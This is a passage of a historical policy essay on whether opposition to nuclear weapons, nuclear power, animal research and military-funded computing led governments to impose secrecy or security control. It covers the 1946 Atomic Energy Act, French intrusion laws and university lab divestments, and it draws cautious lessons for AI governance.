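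The drafters had meant to limit the commission's power. They wanted it to enforce secrecy but not decide what was secret, so Congress defined what was secret in the statute and left the commission only the power to declassify. Wellerstein calls this "monstrously bad reasoning" and considers the outcome much worse than the May-Johnson bill, which would have treated atomic secrets like other military secrets.

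The drafters also gave little thought to people outside the government who might work out restricted data independently, since the state then had a near-monopoly on the field. Nine young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, had already done so. In the autumn of 1945 they held seminars based on published papers and the government's own account of the Manhattan Project, then wrote a textbook to show that secrecy was futile. One chapter described implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, at a time when even the word was taboo.

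An official alleged that the authors had seen secret reports, and they replied that "implosion" was in the dictionary. Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, advised the War Department not to comment, because asking for specific cuts would reveal what was secret. Groves insisted that the section on bomb design be removed, and the authors gave in.

Their troubles continued under the civilian commission, which worried about the thirty or forty copies of the draft already in circulation. An FBI agent suggested that the lead author write down from memory who had them. The book appeared in late 1948, without the bomb design and already out of date. At a security clearance hearing that year, a former graduate student's work on the book was held against him.

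David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, hoped to run a fairly open agency, but the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the exposure of the spy Klaus Fuchs and leaks from the debate over the hydrogen bomb undid his efforts. Sudha Setty, another reviewer of Wellerstein's book, notes that officials also used secrecy to cover up failures in the nuclear programme, some of which seriously harmed people and the environment.

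### Did the warnings cause the secrecy?

Strict secrecy was more than three years old when the scientists' campaign began, so the campaign cannot have created it. *Security Classification of Information*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as continuing the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls". The scientists' warnings could at most help explain what the Act added, chiefly the born-secret rule and harsher penalties.

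The best evidence that talk of danger helped justify secrecy is Truman's statement to Congress in October 1945. He admitted that restricting scientific communication might seem "drastic and far-reaching", but said the bomb involved forces "too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts". That resembles the scientists' language, but Hiroshima had shown the danger two months earlier, so Truman didn't need a petition to learn of it. He was also urging Congress to act quickly on atomic legislation while his administration backed the Army's bill, which the scientists later defeated.

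The Army had sought continued control before the campaign started, which also counts against the warnings as a cause. Rindzevičiūtė notes that no Soviet scientists were calling for international control in the 1940s and that the bomb's designers formed the "grassroots" of Soviet nuclear secrecy. The bomb therefore became secret there without a protest movement, but this is only weak evidence against the warnings as a cause, because Stalin's government kept a great deal secret. Britain is a better comparison for the born-secret rule because it was a democracy with its own bomb project. Wellerstein says it put nuclear information under the Official Secrets Act, its general secrecy law. The bomb's military value can explain why both countries wanted secrecy, but not why the United States created a separate legal category for nuclear information.

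The spy scandal is a better explanation for the change in the bill. Wellerstein, who spent a decade in the archives, says it led McMahon and his colleagues to change their position. Even if Groves leaked the story as a pretext and wasn't much worried by it himself, it persuaded senators whose votes the bill needed to pass. Soviet espionage was also worse than the Canadian case suggested. In December 1946 an Army codebreaker found a list of Los Alamos scientists in a wartime Soviet cable.

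The scientists' warnings may still have made secrecy easier to accept. Lebovic and Mistry argue that the people who designed atomic secrecy believed that the bomb was different in kind from earlier weapons and that only the United States could be trusted with it. The scientists had spent months telling the public that the bomb was different, and a separate secrecy system for nuclear information makes little sense unless it is. A senator could accept their warning about the weapon while rejecting their advice about openness. But Lebovic and Mistry also note that officials first made the project secret when nobody knew whether a bomb would work, so belief in its unique horror can't explain those decisions. And in Wellerstein's account of the April amendments, no senator cites the scientists' warnings as a reason for secrecy.

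The opposite view, that the military would have had more control without the scientists' campaign, has much stronger support. Groves expected Congress to pass the Army's bill, and at first this seemed likely. After the scientists protested, a committee reopened the bill, the president abandoned it, and the final law put civilians in charge. McMahon's ambition also helped defeat the Army's bill, as did a Congress that Hunt describes as sceptical of a state-dominated nuclear industry. Still, it is hard to see why the Army would have lost without organized opposition from the scientists who had built the bomb.

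The scientists' campaign may have contributed to the stricter secrecy by delaying legislation. If Congress had passed the Army's May-Johnson bill in the autumn of 1945, the United States would have had an atomic energy law with ordinary secrecy rules before the spy story broke. Because the scientists stopped that bill, Congress was still working on a replacement in February 1946. The replacement had no secrecy provisions, so its drafters had to improvise some during a spy scare. This explanation is speculative, because Congress could have toughened the Army's law after the scandal, and a commission close to the military might have been just as secretive in practice. But it fits the sequence of events better than the idea that warnings of catastrophe persuaded Congress to hide the science.

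### *United States v. The Progressive*

For three decades few people tested the limits of the born-secret rule. The secrecy law remained in the 1970s, even after critics had protested at nuclear weapons and power sites and a 1963 treaty had banned all but underground tests. Then students began designing bombs from published sources to argue for better protection of fissile material, though they agreed to censor themselves.

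Howard Morland, an antinuclear activist, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, in which he claimed to explain the Teller-Ulam design, which makes hydrogen bombs possible. He took most of his information from encyclopedias and other public sources. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* reports that people like Morland believed that taking such secrets from the state would advance democracy and peace.

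The Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's secrecy powers, could ignore Morland's article and hope few people noticed it, but going to court would suggest to readers that he was right. It offered to edit out the sensitive parts, which gave the editors the confrontation they wanted. In 1979 the government declared the article restricted data and won a temporary ban on its publication.

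On appeal, the judges doubted that something assembled from readily available information could be a secret, and officials struggled to establish what was already public. "Nobody really knew, and nobody could know, what was out there," a Justice Department lawyer admitted. The government dropped the case before the court ruled.

Wellerstein's account, in which the case ended without a ruling, is more convincing than Hunt's claim that an appeals court opinion invalidated the concept of restricted data, partly because the category is still law. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* sets out how officials may release such information. The case therefore weakened the born-secret rule but left it in force. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) covered restricted data in the same report as invention secrecy and public cryptography, two other areas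 where the government wanted to restrict what private researchers published.

The causal link is much clearer here than in 1946. Morland's opposition led the government to impose a control it would not otherwise have sought. But the control applied to one article, relied on a rule already decades old, and collapsed within months. Michael Falcone, also in the roundtable, suggests that officials often defended the restricted data category so fiercely because they knew how weak it was and feared that a court might dismantle the whole system.

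### The limits of the nuclear analogy for AI

Writers on AI policy often turn to this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear technology to draw lessons for AI. These works report large differences between the two technologies. A nuclear weapon has one narrow purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Inspectors can look for uranium and the plants that process it, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Limits on chips may work somewhat like limits on uranium, but a leaked file of model weights has no direct nuclear equivalent. AI also changes quickly, and people disagree about its risks far more than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima.

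Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite these differences. Nuclear history can supply concepts, widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss, and show what is likely to fail. For example, Toby Ord uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue against leaving AI safety work until just before powerful systems arrive. If secrets leak as quickly as they did in the 1940s, rivals will be close behind and there will be little time for safety. Other writers in the review urge caution, because the early nuclear age is a single case that nobody can rerun with different choices.

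Ownership matters most for the question of state takeover. In 1945 the government already owned the bomb, the plants and most of the secrets, so the scientists were arguing about which part of the state should control them. Frontier AI labs are private companies, so a law that made all data on advanced AI "born secret", or classified from the moment it is created, would immediately cover commercial products and published research. Both companies and scientists would have reason to fight it.

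The best comparison for AI warnings may be Szilard's warnings before the war, when nobody had yet built a bomb and policymakers depended on experts to tell them that one was possible. By the autumn of 1945 everyone knew what the bomb could do, so the physicists could tell officials little about its power. Katja Grace's study of Szilard, which Hatz reviews, found that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success, and that his push for secrecy among physicists probably contributed to later censorship. That is better evidence than anything from 1946 that experts can help bring about state secrecy, although Szilard, unlike the later campaigners, had asked for secrecy himself.

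## Break-ins, attacks and threats: when the opponents become the security problem

Howard Morland challenged nuclear secrecy with a magazine article. Other opponents of nuclear technology have climbed fences, blocked lorries and hung banners from reactor buildings, and a few have killed people. Such acts show officials that outsiders can reach the technology.

A guard who sees people running towards a reactor can't know whether they are carrying a banner or explosives. Pintat (2015) therefore concludes in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*, a report to the French Senate, that officers must presume any intrusion is terrorist until they are certain it is peaceful. Under that rule, protesters take up the time of counter-terrorism units, and there is a reason for intelligence officers to monitor the protesters' organizations and for details of fences and patrols to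 be kept secret. But the police can take charge of the perimeter while the same company continues to run the reactor.

### The plutonium economy

In the 1970s some critics predicted that nuclear power would need far more policing than this. The industry expected uranium to run short, so it planned to separate plutonium from used fuel and burn it in new reactors. Plutonium can also be made into bombs, so a "plutonium economy" would put bomb material into ordinary commerce.

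Russell Ayres worked out the legal consequences in *Policing Plutonium* (1975), an article in a Harvard civil liberties journal. The government would have to vet workers and watch groups that might steal plutonium. If a theft occurred, it would want to search homes on a scale that courts normally forbid, and judges would find it hard to refuse when a city might be at risk. Ayres argued that reasonable people guarding plutonium would end up doing these things even if they weren't power-hungry.

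A British royal commission chaired by the physicist Brian Flowers raised the same worry in *Nuclear Power and the Environment* (1976). It most feared that surveillance would grow gradually, and that a serious incident would force a sudden tightening of security once the country was too dependent on plutonium to give it up. It advised delaying that dependence for as long as possible. Robert Jungk went further in *Der Atomstaat* (1977), arguing that nuclear power in general would push democracies towards authoritarian rule, because governments could not tolerate much dissent around a technology so vulnerable to error and sabotage.

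All three treated security control as a result of the technology, and so as a reason to reject it. Their argument presents protesters mainly as people the state would watch. The United States never fully tested the prediction, because President Carter put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely in 1977. France went ahead with reprocessing, and Global Chance's *Transports, a weak link in the nuclear chain*, a critical account by French energy experts, argues that this greatly increased the number of dangerous shipments on public roads.

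### France's secrecy order of 2003

In February 2003 Greenpeace activists blocked a lorry carrying plutonium in Chalon-sur-Saône. In May the group launched a website that published volunteers' observations of other shipments. On July 24 the French government signed an order that made information about the protection of nuclear materials, including their transport, a national defence secret. It published the order on August 9, during the summer holidays. Greenpeace (2003) said it was the target and refused to take its information down.

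The government gave a different reason for the order. In a parliamentary question, *Question écrite n° 26530*, the Socialist deputy Mesquida asked for its repeal and warned that it would criminalize the work of associations and journalists. The economy ministry replied, without mentioning Greenpeace, that it wanted to protect data that could help people attack or steal nuclear materials.

Global Chance reports that security officials said their protection relied on spotting anyone who watched the convoys, and that they had spotted Greenpeace. They argued that if the group published what it saw, a real attacker could skip the watching and avoid detection. This is a better argument than critics allowed, because publication could remove a layer of defence. But the weakness existed before Greenpeace described it, and officials could have made the shipments less predictable. On Global Chance's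 account, they treated the publicity as the problem instead.

Critics also suspected the industry. In WISE's *New French regulation makes nuclear industry secret military activities* (2003), Corinne Castanier of the radiation-monitoring group CRIIRAD alleged that the state fuel company Areva-Cogéma had asked for the order. Areva told *Le Monde* that nobody had consulted it and that officials had said it need not change what it published. Neither side offered proof. Greenpeace pointed out that the order, read literally, also covered much of Areva's own website. If officials still told Areva that it need not change anything, they probably meant the order for others, which is awkward for the government.

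The order's critics quoted different penalties. Castanier wrote of up to seven years in prison, while a deputy, in a question recorded by the Assemblée nationale, cited five years and a €75,000 fine. French law includes both penalties, with the longer term for people entrusted with a secret and the shorter one for outsiders who disclose it.

Greenpeace's campaign probably affected the order's timing and breadth, but it can't explain the underlying policy. France already controlled nuclear materials under a 1980 law and a 1981 decree, and Pintat says the government had been reorganizing nuclear security around terrorism since the September 11 attacks.

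The opposition also helped to narrow the order. CRIIRAD organized a petition, and environmental and journalists' groups brought two court challenges. In January 2004 the government issued a second order that limited secrecy to information whose release could harm the physical protection of the most sensitive materials. The ministry said people had misread the first order. It also promised a transparency law, which Parliament passed in 2006. That law, *Loi n° 2006-686 du 13 juin 2006* (Journal officiel, 2006), made the nuclear safety regulator independent of the government.

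It was still hard to separate safety from security. The 2006 law defines nuclear security to include both reactor safety and the prevention of malicious acts. Enerzine reported that in the same year the domestic intelligence service detained Stéphane Lhomme, an antinuclear spokesman, for publishing a classified document from the electricity company EDF. Antinuclear groups said the document showed that a new reactor design could not withstand an airliner deliberately flown into it. Both people living near a reactor and potential attackers would have good reason to want that information. Greenpeace then put the document on its website.

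### France's intrusion law of 2015

The evidence that protest caused a security measure is much stronger for France's next nuclear law. Pintat counts about fifteen actual or attempted intrusions by antinuclear activists since 1996. Only four took place before 2011, when the Fukushima accident in Japan revived fears about nuclear power. In March 2014 about sixty activists forced their way into the Fessenheim plant and reached the top of a reactor dome. A court gave fifty-five of them two-month suspended sentences for trespassing in a home, because French law had no specific offence for entering a civilian nuclear plant.

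Officials said they were tightening security at nuclear plants because of the protesters. In an answer recorded by the Assemblée nationale, the government said the police and gendarmerie had signed an agreement in July 2013, after one such intrusion, to improve intelligence on "this particular threat". The government had been studying changes to the plants' legal status since October 2012. *Nucléaire le gouvernement veut stopper les intrusions de Greenpeace* (2014), an article in *Le Monde*, reported that the authorities hoped to use larger fines to penalize Greenpeace itself, because courts had so far punished only the activists who took part.

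Pintat concedes that no intrusion had endangered a plant's safety. He argues for a new law because intrusions tie up forces meant to counter terrorists, expose staff and activists to danger, and might one day give cover to an attacker posing as a protester. The first two points are solid. The third was speculative, but he was writing four months after the January 2015 attacks in Paris, when senators had little reason to dismiss it.

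The original bill, by the deputy Claude de Ganay, came close to militarizing the plants. It would have classed them as "highly sensitive defence zones", a status for places holding military assets whose loss could cause very serious harm. Soldiers guarding such a zone are not criminally liable if, after warnings, they use the force necessary to stop an intruder. The National Assembly's rapporteur rejected this because it would have brought military-style protection to every major civilian nuclear site. It would also have caused difficulties for operators, who admit thousands of employees and contractors every day.

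Parliament created a criminal offence instead. Under the final text, Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative au renforcement de la protection des installations civiles* (2015), simple intrusion carries up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. The maximum rises to three years and €45,000 for people acting in a group, and to seven years and €100,000 if they are armed or belong to an organized gang. Courts can also fine organizations. Beaussonie (2016), in *Loi n° 2015-588 du 2 juin 2015*, notes that the basic penalty was the same as for trespassing in a home. The system built around it was new, and also punishes attempts and people who encourage others to commit the offence. Greenpeace activists rarely enter a plant alone, so the heavier penalties mattered most to them.

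Since 2009, each of EDF's nuclear power stations has housed a platoon of about forty gendarmes. EDF pays for these gendarmes, who have military status and train with the gendarmerie's elite intervention unit. Pintat describes their main purpose as fighting terrorists, and they were deployed before most of the intrusions. Protest therefore explains the new offence much better than it explains the gendarmes' presence. EDF continued to run the reactors, and the civilian regulator continued to inspect them. The French state had dominated nuclear power since the 1940s, long before the intrusions.

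Intrusions continued despite the law. In October 2017 Greenpeace activists entered the Cattenom plant and let off fireworks to show how exposed it was. According to Greenpeace's *Cattenom nine activists face jail for sounding the alarm bell*, a court sentenced two people to two months in jail the following February. Chronicle.lu's *Metz Court of Appeal Overturns Greenpeace Activists' Prison Sentence for Cattenom Break-in* (2020) reports that appeal judges removed the prison terms but left Greenpeace France itself with more than €200,000 to pay.

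Parliament voted for harsher penalties in 2023, but the constitutional court struck them down in *Décision no 2023-851 DC du 21 juin 2023* (Conseil constitutionnel, 2023) because they were unrelated to the bill members had attached them to. The court did not rule on whether the penalties were excessive. Two years later, Nury, Bourgeaux and colleagues (2025) sought a three-year maximum for the basic offence in *Amendement n° CE152*, arguing that intrusions were multiplying and existing penalties no longer deterred anyone.

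The French government also expanded surveillance in April 2024, when it authorized a gendarmerie database that includes people involved in events "revealing a risk" to nuclear security. The database can hold their details for up to five years after the latest event, and they have no right to object. Greenpeace and other groups sued, but the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, ruled against them in *Collectif d'action contre l'enfouissement des déchets radioactifs et autres* (2025). The court accepted that some of these events were mainly acts of expression or protest, but held that recording some of the participants did not restrict their freedoms excessively, given the aim of public safety.

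The Flowers commission had feared surveillance that grew in small steps, and this looks much like that. Jungk's authoritarian state did not arrive, since French activists could still sue the government, publish their complaints and win a reduced sentence on appeal. Plutonium also explains less of the security than Ayres expected, because the intrusion law and the gendarmes protect ordinary power stations as well as plants that separate plutonium.

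### Britain's trespass offence

Britain created a similar offence in the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005, which made it a crime to trespass on sites designated by a minister. According to the Home Office's *Post-Legislative Assessment of the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005* (2010), intruders had entered royal premises several times without facing prosecution. Those intrusions, rather than nuclear protest, led to the offence. Ministers first designated thirteen defence sites and later added sixteen royal, government and parliamentary ones.

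Legislators left nuclear power stations out of the trespass offence in 2005, even though Greenpeace activists had entered the Sizewell B power station in 2002 and 2003. Parliament extended the offence to all licensed nuclear sites through the Terrorism Act 2006, which was introduced as a bill after the London bombings of July 2005. Protest may have made the change look useful, but this sequence suggests that terrorism was the main cause.

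Parliament's human rights committee called the original powers "a sledgehammer to crack a nut" and in 2009 recommended repeal. The offence remains in law, and the current text of *Offence of trespassing on designated site* covers nuclear sites out to the edge of their protected perimeter. It restricts entry to these sites but does not affect who operates the reactors.

### Animal research

Animal research is a better test of whether attacks alone bring a field under state security control, because most of it has little military value. From the 1970s, activists broke into laboratories, freed animals, set fires and threatened scientists at home, but the field did not come under security control.

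In 1992 the US Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Protection Act, which made it a federal crime to disrupt an animal business or laboratory by deliberately stealing or damaging its property, with much heavier penalties if someone was hurt or killed. Prosecutors seldom used it, and their first case, in 1998, concerned the release of mink from fur farms. The most important case came in March 2006, when a jury convicted six campaigners and the organization Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty USA. They had campaigned against the testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences and the firms that did business with it, partly through websites that published the names and addresses of targets. The six received prison sentences of one to six years. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2009, though it recognized that the Constitution protected some of what they had published.

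Supporters of a tougher law argued that the 1992 Act did too little for people threatened at home or for a laboratory's banks, insurers and suppliers. The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of November 2006 covered them and put "terrorism" in the title. The year before, an FBI official had told the Senate that animal rights and environmental extremists were the country's leading domestic terrorism threat. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* attributes at least 189 arson and vandalism attacks to the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front over more than three decades, with no deaths. The absence of deaths makes the official's description striking, though the damage sometimes ran to millions of dollars.

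The 2006 Act exempts peaceful picketing and other expression protected by the Constitution. Prosecutors tested the limits of this exemption in 2009 by charging four Californians over demonstrations at researchers' homes. A judge dismissed the charges the next year because the indictment did not describe their alleged conduct clearly enough. Five other activists sued, saying they had given up lawful protest for fear of the Act. An appeals court rejected their case in 2014 because they did not face a credible threat of prosecution. Some people evidently did protest less, but the courts never had to establish how many, or whether their fear was reasonable.

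HSToday credits the crackdown after September 11, and especially the FBI's Operation Backfire of 2004–2008, with greatly reducing this kind of violence in the United States. Operation Backfire was mainly an arson investigation. Ordinary detective work may therefore have mattered more than the new terrorism statute, which Congress passed when the investigation was well under way.

Britain acted at about the same time. The Home Office traces several parts of the 2005 Act to a strategy against animal rights extremists published in July 2004. The Act made it an offence to harass people in their homes, or to harass people in order to stop lawful activities. It let police order someone away from a house and forbid them to return for up to three months. Other sections made it a crime to harm an animal research organization by intimidating the people and firms that dealt with it.

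Prosecutors still won their best-known case under a much older law. In 2009 a court jailed seven members of the British campaign against Huntingdon for between four and eleven years for conspiracy to blackmail. Attacks fell sharply in the second half of the decade. The new offences, the prosecutions and better policing came within a few years of one another, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

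Violence and intimidation sometimes succeeded before the police brought them under control. In Spain, the Basque separatist group ETA murdered two senior engineers at the Lemóniz nuclear plant in 1981 and 1982, and the plant never opened. Cambridge University abandoned a planned primate laboratory in 2004, citing costs that included security. Contractors withdrew from a new animal laboratory at Oxford the same year, but the university found others, kept their names secret and finished the building. It also obtained an injunction that limited where and when protesters, peaceful as well as violent, could demonstrate nearby.

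Animal research became guarded and secretive, and scientists were reluctant to say in public what they did, but universities and companies continued to direct the work. Britain's interior ministry has licensed the experiments since 1876, so its role is not evidence that the attacks brought research under police control. Much of the secrecy later receded. In 2014 more than seventy British research bodies signed a concordat on openness, promising to explain their use of animals to the public. Such a promise would have been very difficult to make while their staff were finding explosives under their cars. In securitization theory, this change is called desecuritization, although the criminal offences remained in law.

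### Attacks on computing

Computing is a harder test because it has always had great military value, which would have given an alarmed government a second reason to take it over.

In France, a clandestine group called CLODO (roughly, the "Committee to Liquidate or Divert Computers") attacked computer companies around Toulouse between 1980 and 1983. Its members described the computer as a tool for filing, controlling and repressing people. The police never publicly identified them. One of the group's targets was CII-Honeywell-Bull, France's main computer maker, and the state took control of it in 1982.

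The sabotage came before the nationalization of Honeywell-Bull but does not seem to have caused it. The Socialists and Communists had put the company on their list of firms to nationalize in 1972, eight years before the first attack, and the government elected in 1981 took over banks and several other industrial groups at the same time. Nor was the nationalization security control as defined here, because the company stayed a commercial business under an industrial policy and did not pass to the army or the police.

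Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people in the United States and injured many more between 1978 and 1995. His targets included computer scientists and the owner of a computer shop. The government responded with a very large manhunt, while also handing much of computing over to private business. His last bomb killed a man on April 24, 1995. Six days later, the National Science Foundation shut down the publicly funded network that had been the backbone of the early internet, leaving commercial companies to carry the traffic.

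Kaczynski's case is fairly weak evidence. Investigators did not know for certain what he opposed until he explained himself in letters and a manifesto in 1995, and his victims did not all belong to one laboratory or programme that the state could have taken over. CLODO is a better test because it announced its aims from the start, but it was small, did limited damage and soon disappeared. Neither case shows how a government would respond to a sustained campaign against a few irreplaceable sites. HSToday places recent attacks and threats against AI companies in the same history of "anti-tech extremism", and those companies do depend on a few very expensive buildings.

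Kaczynski and CLODO also attacked computing from the outside. They did not use computers as weapons, so their crimes gave officials no new reason to fear the technology itself, unlike the anthrax letters of 2001, which gave officials a new reason to fear biology.

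## Protest that moves military research elsewhere

Oxford University finished its animal laboratory by changing contractors. Sponsors of military research have had more options when opponents made a site difficult to use. They could transfer a laboratory to a new owner, hire a different company or move nuclear tests underground.

Displacement is the move of contested work to a place, contractor or agency that opponents cannot reach. It begins when opposition makes the work harder or more expensive to do in an open place, through delays, guards or bad publicity. The sponsor still wants the work and can still pay for it, so the work moves somewhere opponents have less chance to see or stop it. A move made only to get cheap land or power is not displacement, and a government that puts data centers on military land may have only that motive. Displacement does not always tighten security control.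 In the cases below, the armed forces already paid for the work, and much of it was already secret. The main question is whether people outside the military lost a say in it.

### MIT and the Draper Laboratory

In 1969 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the Instrumentation Laboratory, which the engineer Charles Stark Draper had founded in the 1930s. Its staff designed the guidance systems for the Apollo 11 Moon mission and for the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missiles. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that the Pentagon supplied about $27 million a year, half the laboratory's budget. According to Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*, the Instrumentation Laboratory and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory together accounted for almost 70 percent of the $176 million MIT spent on research in fiscal 1969.

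Antiwar students and professors objected most to the Poseidon, a missile that carried several warheads. Morgan, O’Connor and Hoag (1998) note in *Draper at 25*, the laboratory's anniversary history, that many of the student activists wanted MIT to keep the laboratory but have it stop or limit its weapons research, or turn to peaceful work. A panel of students, faculty and laboratory staff also assumed that MIT would keep it, and recommended less weapons work and less secrecy. MIT's executive committee then ruled out new work on weapons meant for operational use. A committee under a chemistry professor, nicknamed the "Morals Committee", began vetting each research proposal. Doubts about whether Trident I, the Navy's next missile, met the new standard delayed the laboratory's proposal to work on it.

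For a few months, people outside the project could delay a nuclear missile's guidance system on moral grounds, but MIT gave up that power when it let the laboratory go. In May 1970 its president announced that the laboratory's programmes did not fit the new policy and that MIT would divest it. The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs* reported that the decision did not affect Lincoln Laboratory, which did broader development work. The Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed after Draper, became an independent non-profit corporation in July 1973.

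The Draper laboratory continued its missile work after separating from MIT. The Navy deployed Trident I with a Draper guidance system in 1979, and the laboratory also worked on the Air Force's MX, a missile with up to ten warheads. A retired Air Force general became the independent laboratory's first president, and the Pentagon's research director, who had helped arrange the separation, later joined the laboratory's board. Morgan and colleagues list easier decision-making, without MIT's hierarchy, as one benefit of independence. The protesters had managed to influence that hierarchy.

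The Draper Laboratory was still easy to find after it moved into a new building near MIT in 1976. In *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*, Wiltshire reported in 1980 that the laboratory kept its ties to the university and worked mostly on nuclear guidance. Opponents now had to persuade Cambridge voters instead of a university committee, and in 1983 the voters rejected a "nuclear free" initiative by 60 percent to 40.

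Divestment satisfied people who thought a university should not design weapons for deployment, but it did not stop the missiles, and those who wanted them stopped also lost the committee. The committee might not have helped them for long, since the Navy could probably have taken Trident to an industrial contractor if MIT had refused the work. But the Navy would then have lost its most experienced designers, whereas divestment kept the team together.

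### Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute

Universities had found ways around their own rules before the large protests. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) cites a Stanford official who observed in 1966 that Harvard publicly banned classified research but let its staff do some as consultants or through joint programmes with MIT.

Stanford set up the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946 to do contract research, mainly for business. By 1969 SRI held $28.7 million in military contracts, while the university itself held $16.4 million. SRI's projects included chemical weapons and counterinsurgency in Southeast Asia. Protesters also objected to the classified electronics research on campus, and in April 1969 they occupied one of the laboratories for nine days. That month the engineering dean said his school would accept no more classified contracts, and the academic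 senate adopted rules that effectively ended classified research at the university.

Some of the work moved elsewhere. When another campus laboratory closed, twenty-five of its staff went to SRI with $800,000 in contracts, and six more started businesses. Stanford's electronics laboratories had held about $2 million in classified contracts that broke the new rules, so a good part of the banned research seems to have continued under other employers.

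Most members of a faculty-student committee wanted Stanford to sell SRI with a binding promise not to do chemical weapons, counterinsurgency or other "morally offensive" research. A radical minority wanted Stanford to take control of SRI and convert it to other purposes. The trustees sold it without restrictions, arguing that restraints would cripple a first-rate research organization. SRI also closed an annex near the campus, which Leslie notes removed a major target for protesters.

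Time's *The Magician And the Think Tank* later put SRI's annual revenue at $70 million and its staff at 2,600, and described some of its military research as highly classified. Its revenue had been $64 million in 1968, so it had probably not grown after inflation. INFORMS's *A History of Stanford Research Institute* says SRI kept growing after the separation but struggled to keep its income steady. Independence evidently neither shut SRI out of military work nor greatly increased its revenue.

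Professors who opposed secrecy because it conflicts with open teaching won a victory, since Stanford's students no longer worked on campus projects they couldn't discuss. But Stanford still took military money, and students soon compiled a file of about a hundred Defense Department contracts there. Protest faded after 1970, perhaps partly because SRI had left, although Leslie gives more weight to exhaustion and to radicals who turned to vandalism.

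### Michigan's Willow Run Laboratories

The University of Michigan had kept its secret research at a distance from the start. In 1946 it opened the Willow Run Laboratories in a former bomber factory about fifteen miles from the centre of town. The Atomic Energy Commission physicist Henry Smyth boasted that laboratories partly detached from their universities gave the government "secrecy, and big groups of scientists who will take orders" (quoted in Rohde, 2026, *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*). Even so, a committee of university officials with security clearances reviewed Willow Run's contracts and results.

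Experts at the University of Michigan's Willow Run Laboratories developed sensors that American forces used to detect guerrillas in Vietnam, and some travelled there to help. In 1968 the university barred contracts whose specific purpose was to kill or incapacitate people, and restricted secret research. In 1972 it cut its ties to the laboratories, which became a non-profit corporation, the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan. A hostile local article, *Willow Run War Labs Seek County Aid*, said the state and the university had designed the change to let military research continue despite protest. The Michigan Daily reported years later that the military still paid for two-thirds of the institute's research, the same share as in 1970. Another local article, *Military Research*, observed that campus indignation had ended with the separation, even though electronic warfare research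 continued in university departments.

Rohde, who is critical of university weapons research, argues that losing Willow Run neither damaged Michigan's scholarship nor made the country more vulnerable. The second claim is a weak argument for closing such laboratories, because this one kept working for much the same sponsor. Her stronger point is that most universities never went back to running large secret laboratories, so the opponents' victory on campus lasted for decades.

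It may not last at Michigan. In 2024 the university and Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, announced a $1.25 billion computing facility. Los Alamos researchers will have 85 percent of the space, mainly for work on the nuclear stockpile. The old committee at Willow Run could read the contracts, but university officials admit that they probably won't know what happens at the new facility.

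### The Mansfield Amendment and early AI

Senator Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, wanted to move research out of the Pentagon and into civilian agencies. In 1969 Congress adopted his rule as section 203 of a defence bill. It barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* reported that he wanted military funding of academic research to fall to a quarter of what the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, provided. He hoped Congress would give civilian agencies more money, but said that a smaller total for research would be no "national calamity".

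Section 203 had a modest direct effect. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a review by Congress's auditors, found that the armed services had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. The cuts affected $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of that year's research budget. The Navy, for example, dropped a study of tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. In *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (Physics Today, 1970), an Air Force official said that budget cuts had caused the service's losses, and that section 203 mainly helped it choose which projects to cut. Congress loosened the rule the following year, requiring only a potential relationship to a military function.

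GAO found that the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon office that paid for much of AI research, disqualified none of its projects under the Mansfield Amendment. *Funding a Revolution* (National Research Council, 1999) says ARPA's AI funding for the three leading universities "did not cease or even diminish much", although histories of AI often blame the amendment for a funding collapse in the 1970s. After the amendment, however, ARPA's managers had to justify AI by its immediate usefulness to the military, and they asked researchers for more reports and tangible results.

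In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh disputes that the collapse happened. Membership of the main American AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. But membership measures interest rather than grants, and Haigh accepts that the few elite laboratories that had relied on ARPA may have suffered. He dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973, although section 203 already covered the agency in 1970.

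The Mansfield Amendment, passed partly out of concern about military influence, helped make military-funded AI more military. In 1983 DARPA, formerly ARPA, announced a ten-year, $1 billion programme whose goals included an AI assistant for fighter pilots and a self-driving Army vehicle. The amendment had encouraged this kind of project, but the National Research Council also points to a more formal budget process at ARPA and a sceptical British report on AI in 1973. Mansfield could reply that he never meant to civilianize the Pentagon's own research, only to stop universities from depending on it. He partly achieved that, since the National Science Foundation took on more basic research.

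### The test ban and the move underground

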